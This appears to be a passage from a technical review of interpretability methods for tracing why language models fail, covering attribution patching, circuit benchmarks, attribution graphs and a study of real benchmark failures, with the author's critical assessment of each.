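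Their second correction is for effects that nearly cancel. A state might raise the output by 3.0 logits directly and lower it by 2.5 through later layers, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a fifth, the estimate becomes 3.0 − 3.0 = 0. The researchers therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 3.0, so the state no longer disappears from the ranking. In one test, this correction recovered three neurons that had been badly underrated. One had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't be the whole explanation.

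On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than any alternative tested, and the corrected version, AtP\*, generally improved on it. The method did only somewhat worse on two unrelated snippets of text than on carefully matched pairs. However, the prompts were all very short, and Kramár and colleagues tested only the ranking of the parts, not the sizes of the estimated effects. They recommend checking the top-ranked parts with real patches. They also patch random groups of low-ranked parts to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. Heatmaps of input tokens rarely come with such a check.

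### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Methods like these aim to find a circuit, the set of internal parts and connections that produces a certain behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare them. Its tasks include completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the ARC benchmark.

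To test a circuit, they leave it intact and replace everything outside it with states from a corrupted prompt. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct answer over the answer to the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where "empty" means that every part comes from the corrupted prompt. If the lead is 4 in the full model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and take the area between the resulting curve and 1. A perfect method would score 0. This measure suits the study of errors because it also penalises a circuit for leaving out parts that worked against the correct answer.

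The table shows some of the results. The two integrated-gradients versions average the slopes over five steps between the prompts. One mixes the inputs, and the other mixes the internal states at each layer. The information flow routes method selects parts of the model whose outputs resemble the inputs of later parts, and it doesn't use interventions.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
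|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, states | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average across all tasks and models, which shows that gradient-based attribution can predict the results of real interventions when it computes enough gradients. But scores were worse on the hard science questions, the most realistic task in the set. On those questions, plain attribution patching did best, and information flow routes did no better than a random circuit.

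Exact patching did surprisingly worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5, by a large margin. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. It also tests each connection separately, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many together. The researchers also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, an internal version of the planted-cause experiments. On a scale where 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28 at picking out the true connections, below the 0.44 that random scores achieved. Attribution patching scored 0.73, and integrated gradients over internal states scored 0.81.

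The benchmark somewhat favours methods that use the same paired prompts as the evaluation. When attribution patching used average states instead, its score on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that contestants in a later competition on this benchmark improved the results by combining several methods and filtering out parts whose contributions were unstable.

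Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing which procedure a model follows. To test whether a model carries the 1 in addition, Mueller and colleagues look for a place where it might store the carry. They take the stored value from "30 + 47", which needs no carry, and insert it while the model computes "17 + 25". If the model uses this value, it should answer 32 instead of 42. Using distributed alignment search, the strongest method in the comparison, these swaps produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama-3.1. Similar swaps of the chosen answer on easy science questions worked 99% of the time. The 65% could mean that Llama often adds in some other way, or that the search didn't find where it stores the carry.

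This part of the benchmark leaves out every example the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest explaining failures as a future extension.

### Graphs built from a replacement model

Patching shows that a state mattered but not what information it held. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so identifying it as important isn't much use. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this by translating the model into more readable parts before tracing its computation.

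The researchers train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. It has millions of units, called features, but only a few are active on any one token, and many of these have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". The researchers then replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder to get a replacement model. For each prompt, they add the transcoder's error as a fixed term and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their original values. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

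In this frozen version, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If the source feature has an activation $a_s$ and the weight connecting it to the target is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge of the attribution graph is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones. This usually cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, but the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

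An exact match in outputs doesn't guarantee a match in steps, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reversed the activation of the features for a first number ending in 6. The features for the last digit of the sum weakened, those for its rough size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This is direct evidence for the two parallel paths, which no input score could provide. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The 98 fits 9 + 9, which ends in 8, but reversing the features for the 9 gave 91 where the same logic predicts 92.

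The broader checks gave more mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off. The same change had similar effects in the frozen version and the original model one layer later, but the effects diverged increasingly over further layers. Many of the individual case studies are also lenient tests. In these, the researchers usually change a group of features at once, at whichever layers give the largest effect, and check only whether other features rise or fall as predicted.

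The error terms also leave gaps in the graph, because they have no inputs and any path traced back to one stops there. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Many failures also occur on unusual prompts like this. Without the error terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original had got right.

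Like CP-LRP, the graphs can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, because the attention weights are frozen. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to features for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The graphs include only active features, a gap that matters even more for errors. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku invents an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but the graph omits inactive features by default. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional Michael Batkin. The graph could also miss an instruction that the model overlooked,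 since the features that the instruction should have activated would be absent.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. That rate is useful for exploring how a model works, but much less useful for explaining one particular failure.

### Detecting wrong steps from their graphs

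If errors leave recognisable traces in attribution graphs, a program might detect them without a person reading the graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders and built a graph for each step in its written solutions to Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths word problems from GSM8K. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier on these numbers to tell wrong steps from correct ones.

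The table gives the AUROC in percent, which is the probability that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 50. The best existing method in each row uses only the model's output logits.

| Tested on | Best existing method | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
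| Boolean | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors, at least for arithmetic, but the classifier transfers poorly between tasks. After training on Boolean expressions, it did worse than guessing on GSM8K, and only one of the six transfers to a new task beat the best existing method. Training on all three tasks mostly solves this, but requires labelled errors from every kind of task, which someone debugging a new failure won't have.

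Even when the classifier is trained on the right task, its GSM8K result is too weak for practical use. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would also flag 80% of the correct ones, compared with 37% for arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues found that the graphs of wrong steps mostly fall within the range of graphs for correct steps, which helps explain the false alarms. They also say the method needs too much computation for everyday checking.

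The shape of the graph contributed surprisingly little. On arithmetic, removing the measures of how the nodes are connected lowered the AUROC only from 92.5 to 90.9. Removing the measures of feature activity and influence lowered it to 88.3. So the classifier may be detecting something closer to an unusual level of activity than a faulty procedure.

Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to repair an error. Given (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced it to one highly active feature associated with multiplication in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147.

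They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Two repairs show that the approach can work, but they are too few to tell us much about how often it would. The multiplication feature is also right at the end of the calculation, where it may do little more than push the model to write "Multiply". Switching it off shows that the mistake passed through this feature, but doesn't explain why the feature became active too early.

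### Finding a partner for a failing prompt

Patching depends on a well-chosen pair of prompts. The Barcelona and Beijing prompts differ in only one token, the city, so any difference in the output must come from it. Real failures seldom come with a matching prompt, and Tan and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to using patching on them.

For the itinerary with the unwanted comma, replacing "commas" with "emojis" in the prompt would trace only the effect of the ban, while replacing "Shakespearean" with "modern" would trace only the effect of the style. Mueller and colleagues observe that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task under study.

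Patching is especially hard to use when the model has ignored an instruction. If the model ignores a ban on commas, replacing "commas" with "emojis" in the prompt hardly changes the output, so there is little difference for a patch to transfer. The researcher needs a prompt on which the model obeys, perhaps one that repeats the ban at the end. Copying internal states from the successful run into the failing one might show where the instruction lost its influence. But the two prompts have different lengths, so their token positions don't match, and the copied states also carry any other effects of the extra sentence. In a long agent transcript, changing an early message can make the later steps inconsistent with it.

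Multiple-choice benchmarks are an exception. Mueller and colleagues made pairs for the ARC questions by changing the order or the letters of the options and leaving the rest of the question intact. The same method could work on questions the model gets wrong.

Some newer methods don't need the second prompt. Layer-wise Target Propagation, from Jantsch and colleagues, scores attention heads and neurons as well as words in one forward and one backward pass. They say it scales to long inputs, but they tested its scores for internal parts on the same short sentences about names that Mueller and colleagues used. It uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so it may miss the keys and queries behind saturated attention, as plain attribution patching does.

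Other researchers are trying to explain attention itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the features responsible for attention patterns to attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, a method that looks for the signals that make the model attend to a particular token. It needs only one forward pass, with no patching and no replacement model, so in principle it could be applied to a single failing prompt.

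Replacement-model graphs don't need a second prompt either, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that builds them for popular open-weight models. But each model needs its own transcoders, and Tan and colleagues note that researchers have mostly had to use short prompts. Tan's team instead built graphs for their 12,000-token agent transcripts from AttnLRP's relevance scores, which require neither a transcoder nor a matching prompt.

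## Attribution of real benchmark failures

Tan and colleagues ran small open models on four public benchmarks and applied contrastive attribution to the failures. They looked for the cause of each failure in a heatmap or, if that didn't help, in an attribution graph. Most of the experiments described so far used correct answers or errors that researchers had arranged, so this study is closer to what a developer would do.

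### The benchmarks

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. MATH contains competition problems with a single final answer. EvalPlus has the model write short Python functions and runs each one on many test cases. GAIA2, from Meta, puts an agent in a simulated world of messages, calendars, files, contacts and shops. The agent has to complete a request by calling tools while the world changes around it.

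| Benchmark | Model that failed | Failures collected | Share kept (%) | Cases kept (approx.) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B and 4B | 265 | 20.8 | 55 | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0 | 51 | 12,374 |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7 | 37 | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6 | 53 | 169 |

The numbers in the Qwen3 names are parameters in billions. The researchers also studied Olmo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model, at several points in its training.

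Only GAIA2 has long inputs. Inputs in the other three average far below 1,000 tokens, the length at which Zhang and colleagues began their password tests. The evidence about realistic lengths therefore comes from about 51 failures of one model.

### Choosing the two tokens

To find the target token, the researchers gave each failed answer to four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking). Each model picked the first wrong token, and human annotators checked the token with the most votes. For GAIA2, the first wrong token is the one that commits the agent to a course of action that makes the request impossible to fulfill, such as the start of the wrong tool's name. The four models had to ignore earlier planning text and anything the tools returned.

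At least two of the four models chose exactly the same token in 57% of EvalPlus cases, 74% of IFEval cases and 56% of MATH cases. Allowing a distance of three tokens raised all three figures to between 87% and 89%. That allowance is generous because attribution explains the choice of a single token, and three tokens later the model is making a different choice. Annotators approved 79% to 96% of the exact agreements, though a choice within three tokens again counted as a match. Tan and colleagues report no such figures for GAIA2, where the first error is probably hardest to locate.

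The contrast token has to lead to a correct continuation. The researchers first looked for one among the failing model's ten most likely tokens. If that failed, they looked among those of a larger Qwen3 model, and finally chose one by hand. They dropped the case if they found none, or if the wrong token's logit exceeded the contrast token's by 1 or less.

| Reason for dropping a failure (%) | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus | GAIA2 |
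|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output never ended | 17.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 12 |
| No clear target token | 0 | 6.7 | 43.3 | 5 |
| No valid contrast token | 67.3 | 37.7 | 36.8 | 68 |
| Logit difference too small | 1.9 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages would leave 13.5% of the IFEval failures rather than 20.8%, so they may describe a smaller batch.

The contrast requirement limits the sample to failures that changing one token would have corrected. This excludes problems that Qwen3-0.6B cannot solve at all, because no single token would lead it to the right answer. The remaining cases are mostly slips on problems the model could have solved, and their causes may differ from those of the excluded four-fifths of failures.

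The exact choice of contrast token seems to matter less. The researchers tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 cases, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scored input tokens stayed the same. Some of this overlap is automatic because the target token did not change.

### What the heatmaps showed

The researchers sorted the surviving cases by whether the heatmap showed the cause, only the graph did, or neither did. The heatmap showed the cause in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. It did so for 34 of the 57 cases in one group that excludes GAIA2.

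On MATH, by contrast, many errors stayed unexplained even after the researchers studied the graphs. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to calculate $1.0175^{20}$, which is about 1.415. It correctly wrote "1.4" but then gave "0" a higher probability than "1" as the next digit. A heatmap can show that the model used the right numbers, but the mistake lies in how it processed them. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, since their graphs treat each hidden state as one unit.

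These success rates apply only to the failures that passed the filter. On EvalPlus, the annotators found an explanation for 24 of the last 34 cases they labelled. Only 19.6% of EvalPlus failures passed the filter, so this amounts to about 14% of all EvalPlus failures. On MATH, they initially explained 5 of 16 cases, which amounts to about 13% of all MATH failures.

The researchers labeled the failures they could explain in one of three ways: too little weight on relevant tokens, too much weight on irrelevant ones, or both. Too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common on every benchmark. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens was also a major factor on EvalPlus and GAIA2, usually alongside too little weight on relevant ones.

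The example of too much weight comes from EvalPlus. The function should return the even digits between `a` and `b`, and one example in the prompt passes 8 as `a` and 2 as `b`. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop with `range(a`, which returns nothing in that case, while `range(min` would have handled both orders. In the heatmap, "(a" in the function's first line had a high score for Qwen3-0.6B and a much lower one for Qwen3-8B. But "(a" isn't obviously irrelevant, since any correct loop needs `a`. The error could also be described as neglect of the example with 8 and 2, and the heatmap alone doesn't show which description is right.

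Thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, was off for every benchmark except GAIA2. The researchers turned it on for 21 IFEval cases and got the same annotations in 16. In four others, the model took a different path and made its error elsewhere, and in one it never stopped writing. Too little weight on relevant tokens alone accounted for 14 of 20 cases without thinking and 11 of 19 with it. The researchers didn't repeat the check on MATH, where thinking first would probably change the answers most.

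### The comma

In the itinerary case, the word "commas" should get a clearly negative score if the model is taking the ban on commas into account. It did with Qwen3-4B but not with Qwen3-0.6B, so Tan and colleagues use the case as an example of a model giving too little weight to a relevant word.

They also use this example to compare methods, but describe it differently there. They report that the plain gradient scored "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". It is odd for one method to give "commas" both too little weight and high importance. Both can be true if the score was large and positive, but then the word would have encouraged the comma, and the model would not have neglected it. The label "too little weight" applies whether the model neglected the word or the word encouraged the comma, because it only requires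 that the expected negative score be missing.

The comparison also relies on plausibility. The researchers judge the gradient less faithful here because it highlights words that look irrelevant, but the request for a Shakespearean style may well have helped cause the error.

Deleting the ban and measuring the comma's lead again would help show whether the model ignored the ban or the ban encouraged the comma. Rana (2026) did this for a similar kind of instruction in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another model from the Qwen family, 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is". He ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word, and measured how much the instruction reduced the word's probability.

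| Probability of the word without the ban | Model's answer | Prompts | Average reduction due to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Obeyed | 465 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 or more | Disobeyed | 438 | 0.19 |
| Below 0.2 | Obeyed | 942 | 0.02 |
| Below 0.2 | Disobeyed | 62 | −0.41 |

When the word was already very likely, the ban usually lowered its probability, but not enough, which supports the idea of underweighting. When the word was unlikely, the ban made it much more likely in the cases that failed, so naming the word had encouraged it. Across all pressures, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Rana notes that part of the gap between failures and successes is built in, because a failure requires the forbidden word to end up likely. That can't explain why the ban raised the word's probability.

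His study includes another control that the comma case lacks, a comparison with successful responses. He tested whether the failures might be explained by the model attending more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This pattern appeared in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so its frequency in failures isn't strong evidence that it explains them. Tan and colleagues compare failures with larger models on the same prompts but report no heatmaps for prompts on which Qwen3-0.6B succeeded. If "commas" also lacks a negative score when that model obeys a comma ban, the missing negative score doesn't explain the error.

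### The word "First"

In another IFEval prompt, a user asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets after the word "brand". The user's next sentence begins "First repeat the request above" and requires the model to copy the request before answering. Qwen3-0.6B copied the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of moving on to the names. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for "<<", which the researchers chose as the contrast token.

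They found the heatmap of little help. It showed strongly negative scores for "<<" and "brackets", so the model hadn't overlooked these tokens, and a large positive score for "First" in the prompt. They then used an attribution graph to see how these influences developed.

Each node in the graph is a hidden state, with a relevance from AttnLRP's backward pass. To get the edges, the software takes a hidden state $h'_j$ in a later layer and the gradient $g_j$ of $\Delta\ell$ at that state. It holds $g_j$ fixed and works backwards to every hidden state $h_i$ in an earlier layer:

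$$A_{j,i} = \sum_k h_{i,k}\, \frac{\partial\,(h'_j \cdot g_j)}{\partial h_{i,k}}$$

$A_{j,i}$ is the relevance that passes from state $j$ back to state $i$. It is gradient times input, applied between layers with AttnLRP's modified gradients.

For the tonic prompt, the relevance of "First" and "<<" grew at similar rates through the early layers. At layer 16, the relevance of "<<" jumped in magnitude from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First", mainly because of the words "brackets such as". After that, "First" contributed heavily to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while "<<" did so only at layers 22 and 24. The total contribution from "First" was larger, and the model wrote the wrong token.

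This account describes when each side became stronger, which a heatmap can't show, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "First". The model may simply have been copying the prompt and continued into the next sentence. The high score for "First" in the heatmap already suggested this, so another annotator might have counted the case as explained. Rewording the next sentence to start with "Begin by repeating" would test this, because a model that was copying would then write "Begin".

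The contrast token may also be the wrong choice. The user wanted "brand" before each name, so a correct answer might start with "brand" rather than "<<". A graph that used "brand" as the contrast token could look different.

### Patterns across the graphs

A full graph needs one backward pass per token for every pair of layers. Tan and colleagues process $B$ target states at once, which reduces the number of passes for $n$ tokens to $n/B$, rounded up. In batches of eight, a 12,374-token transcript needs 1,547 passes per pair of layers instead of 12,374. The speedup was greater for short inputs. With 63 tokens, batches of 16 cut the time from 0.26 to 0.02 seconds, but with 1,508 tokens, the best batch size only cut it from 6.23 to 2.67 seconds. They report no timings for longer inputs.

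They then prune the graph by keeping the strongest edges between each pair of layers that together carry 85% of the relevance, and dropping whatever has no remaining path to the final position. This makes the graph readable, but it also removes words with little influence, which are the words that matter when a model has neglected something.

The statistical analysis of these graphs starts from 57 clean cases (21 from IFEval, 19 from EvalPlus and 17 from MATH), described as "all" of them, but the first table in this section implies about 145 for the same benchmarks. The IFEval counts may differ because the 21 cases come from Qwen3-0.6B alone, while the 55 in the table cover three models. For EvalPlus, the annotators labelled 19 cases before discussing the categories and 34 afterwards, for the full 53. The analysis therefore seems to include only the first batch of EvalPlus cases, and perhaps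 of MATH cases too. Its graphs cover only the 23 cases that the heatmaps left unexplained, none of which come from GAIA2.

The researchers tried to sort the 23 graphs by how relevance built up across the layers, and found three rough groups of 13, 7 and 3 cases. These groups didn't match a second division based on where the relevance came from. The researchers conclude that no single scheme captures the variety, which is a useful negative result for anyone hoping to classify failures automatically.

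The researchers are more confident about averages across the graphs. Influence from other words peaked in the middle layers, while influence from the first token, an attention sink, grew towards the end. The sharpest changes usually came between layers 20 and 26 of 28. In one MATH case, the graph traced the wrong output token mostly to the first token and the model's internal biases, with little influence from the reasoning in the prompt. A heatmap that greys out the first token can't show this.

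"Bias" means the relevance at the final position that no edge accounts for. It can include relevance that AttnLRP's rules lose, and perhaps relevance on edges that the pruning removed, so part of it may come from the method itself. The scale of the scores is also puzzling. After the last layer, the relevance at the final position should equal the logit difference. It averages 18.85 there, yet the researchers call a logit difference of 5.25 large.

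From these averages, they infer that failures visible in heatmaps come from the middle layers and the rest from late biases. The data can't support that comparison, because the graphs don't include any failures visible in heatmaps. The late changes may not be specific to failures either. In Rana's experiments, the forbidden word emerged only in layers 22 to 27 of a 28-layer model, even without a ban. With the ban, failures and successes also separated in those layers. When he compared failures and successes with the same initial probability, the feed-forward layers pushed harder towards the word in failures, and attention pushed against it less.

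### Masking the highest-scored tokens

To test whether the scores were faithful, Tan and colleagues randomly sampled 60 failures from the four benchmarks. They masked the highest-scored tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures in which the first choice changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100 |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100 |
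| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7 |

This is an improvement on most masking tests, because every case is a real error. The scores seem to pick out tokens that the wrong choice depended on, but it is hard to judge how well, because the researchers report no result for masking random tokens. If masking three random tokens would also change the model's choice, an average of 1.7 is unremarkable. The test also shares the out-of-distribution problem of other masking tests, since a gap in a 54-token prompt could disrupt the model's output whatever word it replaced.

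The researchers call the last column a "fix rate", but it counts every case where the model chose a different token. For example, masking "halls" might make the model replace the comma after "golden" with a full stop, which would count as a fix but leave the user with a broken sentence. A stricter test would require the model to produce the contrast token or, better still, a complete answer that passes the benchmark.

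The comparison may also have been unfair to the gradient. If the researchers used only its magnitude, as is common, its highest-ranked tokens would include some that opposed the error, and masking those makes the error more likely. The difference between 1.7 and 3.7 could then be due more to the missing sign than to AttnLRP being more faithful to what the model computed.

AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP is slight. Tan and colleagues say this agrees with the original AttnLRP paper, but Achtibat and colleagues reported a wide gap there on Wikipedia text. AttnLRP's extra route through the softmax seems to have mattered less on real failures. Tan and colleagues also found that AttnLRP concentrates its scores slightly more. It puts 52% of the total on the top ten content tokens, compared with 51% for CP-LRP and 44% for the gradient. Concentrated scores make a heatmap easier to read, but they can still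 fall on the wrong words.

A more serious gap is that masking from the top of the list never reaches a neglected instruction, so it doesn't test neglect, the most common diagnosis. Confirming neglect would require removing the instruction and finding that the output doesn't change.

This also limits the usefulness of the researchers' suggestion that users read the heatmap and rewrite the parts of the prompt that drove the error. When the model neglects part of the prompt, that part needs rewriting but doesn't score highly. Some of the high-scoring tokens may be the model's own words, such as "halls", which a user can't edit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating scores on the model's own words as evidence about the prompt.

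### How the annotators judged the weights

To call a word "underweighted", an annotator must judge that the word should have mattered and that its score was too low. Two annotators made these judgements from heatmaps, and at first they often disagreed.

| Stage and benchmark | Agreement on whether the cause was visible (%) | Cases | Agreement on the failure pattern (%) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
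| Before discussion, IFEval | 71.4 | 21 | 38.9 | 18 |
| Before discussion, MATH | 50.0 | 16 | 40.0 | 5 |
| Before discussion, EvalPlus | 47.4 | 19 | 58.3 | 12 |
| After discussion, EvalPlus | 88.2 | 34 | 83.3 | 24 |

The annotators' initial agreement on patterns in the IFEval cases was very low, at 38.9%. Two people labelling the cases at random, in the proportions that the researchers eventually reported (70% too little weight, 5% too much and 25% both), would agree in $0.7^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 56\%$ of cases. The annotators presumably started with different definitions.

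Discussion fixed most of this. If the 34 later EvalPlus cases were new to the annotators, as seems likely from the numbers, the improvement wasn't just from remembering agreed answers. But the researchers report agreement after discussion only for EvalPlus, with a 95% interval of 64% to 93% for the patterns, and they report no agreement figures for GAIA2 before or after discussion. High agreement also shows only that two people can apply the same definition, not that the model gave a word too little weight.

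Evidence from outside attribution makes it plausible that models fail by neglecting information they have. *PIVOT* (2026), on refining the plans of language-model agents, reports that agents failed most often by ignoring available information rather than lacking it. However, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) examined seven models on mathematics tasks with added constraints and found that, in most of the steps it tracked, the models attended more to the constraint in failed answers than in successful ones. They failed at the mathematics, perhaps because the constraint distracted them. Giving an instruction more weight is therefore not always better, and attention is not the same as influence.

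### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues asked whether larger models correct these errors for the right reasons. They gave Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B the IFEval prompts that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, together with its partial answers. In most cases the larger models ranked the contrast token above the incorrect one. The researchers then added up the attribution scores for three parts of the input: the instruction (such as the comma ban), the rest of the request, and the answer so far. The instruction's total was zero or slightly positive in the smallest model but clearly negative in the larger ones, where the other two totals were also more negative. When a larger model repeated the error, its totals were similar to the smallest model's.

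The researchers take this as evidence that scaling brings genuine improvements and not superficial ones. But AttnLRP's scores add up roughly to the logit difference. When a model stops preferring the comma, the difference turns negative, so the scores must turn negative somewhere. The only informative part is where. In this invented example, both larger models correct the same error:

| | Instruction | Rest of request | Answer so far | Total |
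|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Larger model that heeds the ban | −2.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| Larger model that likes commas less | 0.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

In the corrected cases, the scores of all three parts turned negative, so the real models fall somewhere between these two. The change in the instruction's score is modest evidence that the larger models follow it more. The change in the other two scores suggests that the larger models were also less likely to write the wrong token in that sentence, perhaps with or without the ban.

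A negative score also can't distinguish understanding from memorisation, although the researchers hope it will. The instruction would get the same negative score if the model had only learned to write " and" whenever "commas" follows "not allowed".

Testing the larger models only on prompts that Qwen3-0.6B failed exaggerates the improvement. Suppose two equally good models each break the comma rule on half of all prompts, independently of each other. On the prompts where the first model failed, the second will follow the rule half the time and appear to be better. The same would happen if their roles were swapped. Larger Qwen3 models may well follow instructions better, but measuring how much of the shift comes from size would require also running Qwen3-0.6B on the larger models' failures.

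The same problem affects the training experiment. The researchers collected IFEval failures from Olmo-3-7B-Think after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They followed the same cases through eight checkpoints from that stage, one after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and three during reinforcement learning. The logit differences fell steadily. The largest change in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, right after the researchers had chosen the failures. A model that had failed some prompts by chance at step 1,000 would show a similar drop.

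Chance doesn't fully explain the declines, since a second drop occurred between steps 8,000 and 10,000, and training on pairs of answers lowered all three totals further. But both drops during fine-tuning came mainly from the rest of the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's score declined more slowly. If the model was learning to obey instructions, one would expect the instruction's score to change most.

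The researchers say that in larger models the sink's influence also shrinks and total relevance becomes more negative. Their main example, a MATH problem, fits the first claim better than the second. Averaged over layers, total relevance was 0.693 in the 0.6B model, −1.288 in the 1.7B model, 0.168 in the 4B model and −0.036 in the 8B model. They define this total as the sum of the contributions from the sink, the other tokens and the residual bias. However, the contributions printed for the smallest model add up to 0.219, not 0.693, and those for the other three models don't match their totals either.

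### Agent transcripts

Attribution would save a developer the most reading on GAIA2, but its results are also hardest to check there. A heatmap of a 12,000-token transcript implies that something in the agent's history caused a wrong step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that testing such a claim requires restoring the agent and its environment to the moment before the failure, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the agent continue. Reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

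The masking test of Tan and colleagues partly meets this standard. It changes the history and reruns the model, but only for one token, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have completed the task. The choice of target token also depends on human or AI readers of the transcript.

The full experiment is difficult because a saved state can omit something that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a tool-using benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random. When they restored the states and continued with a fixed policy, 20 of the 24 runs differed from the original at the higher failure rate, although the saved files were identical. The files hadn't recorded the random-number generator's position. Once they did, all 24 runs matched. The work is a position paper and doesn't measure how often explanations based on transcripts are wrong.

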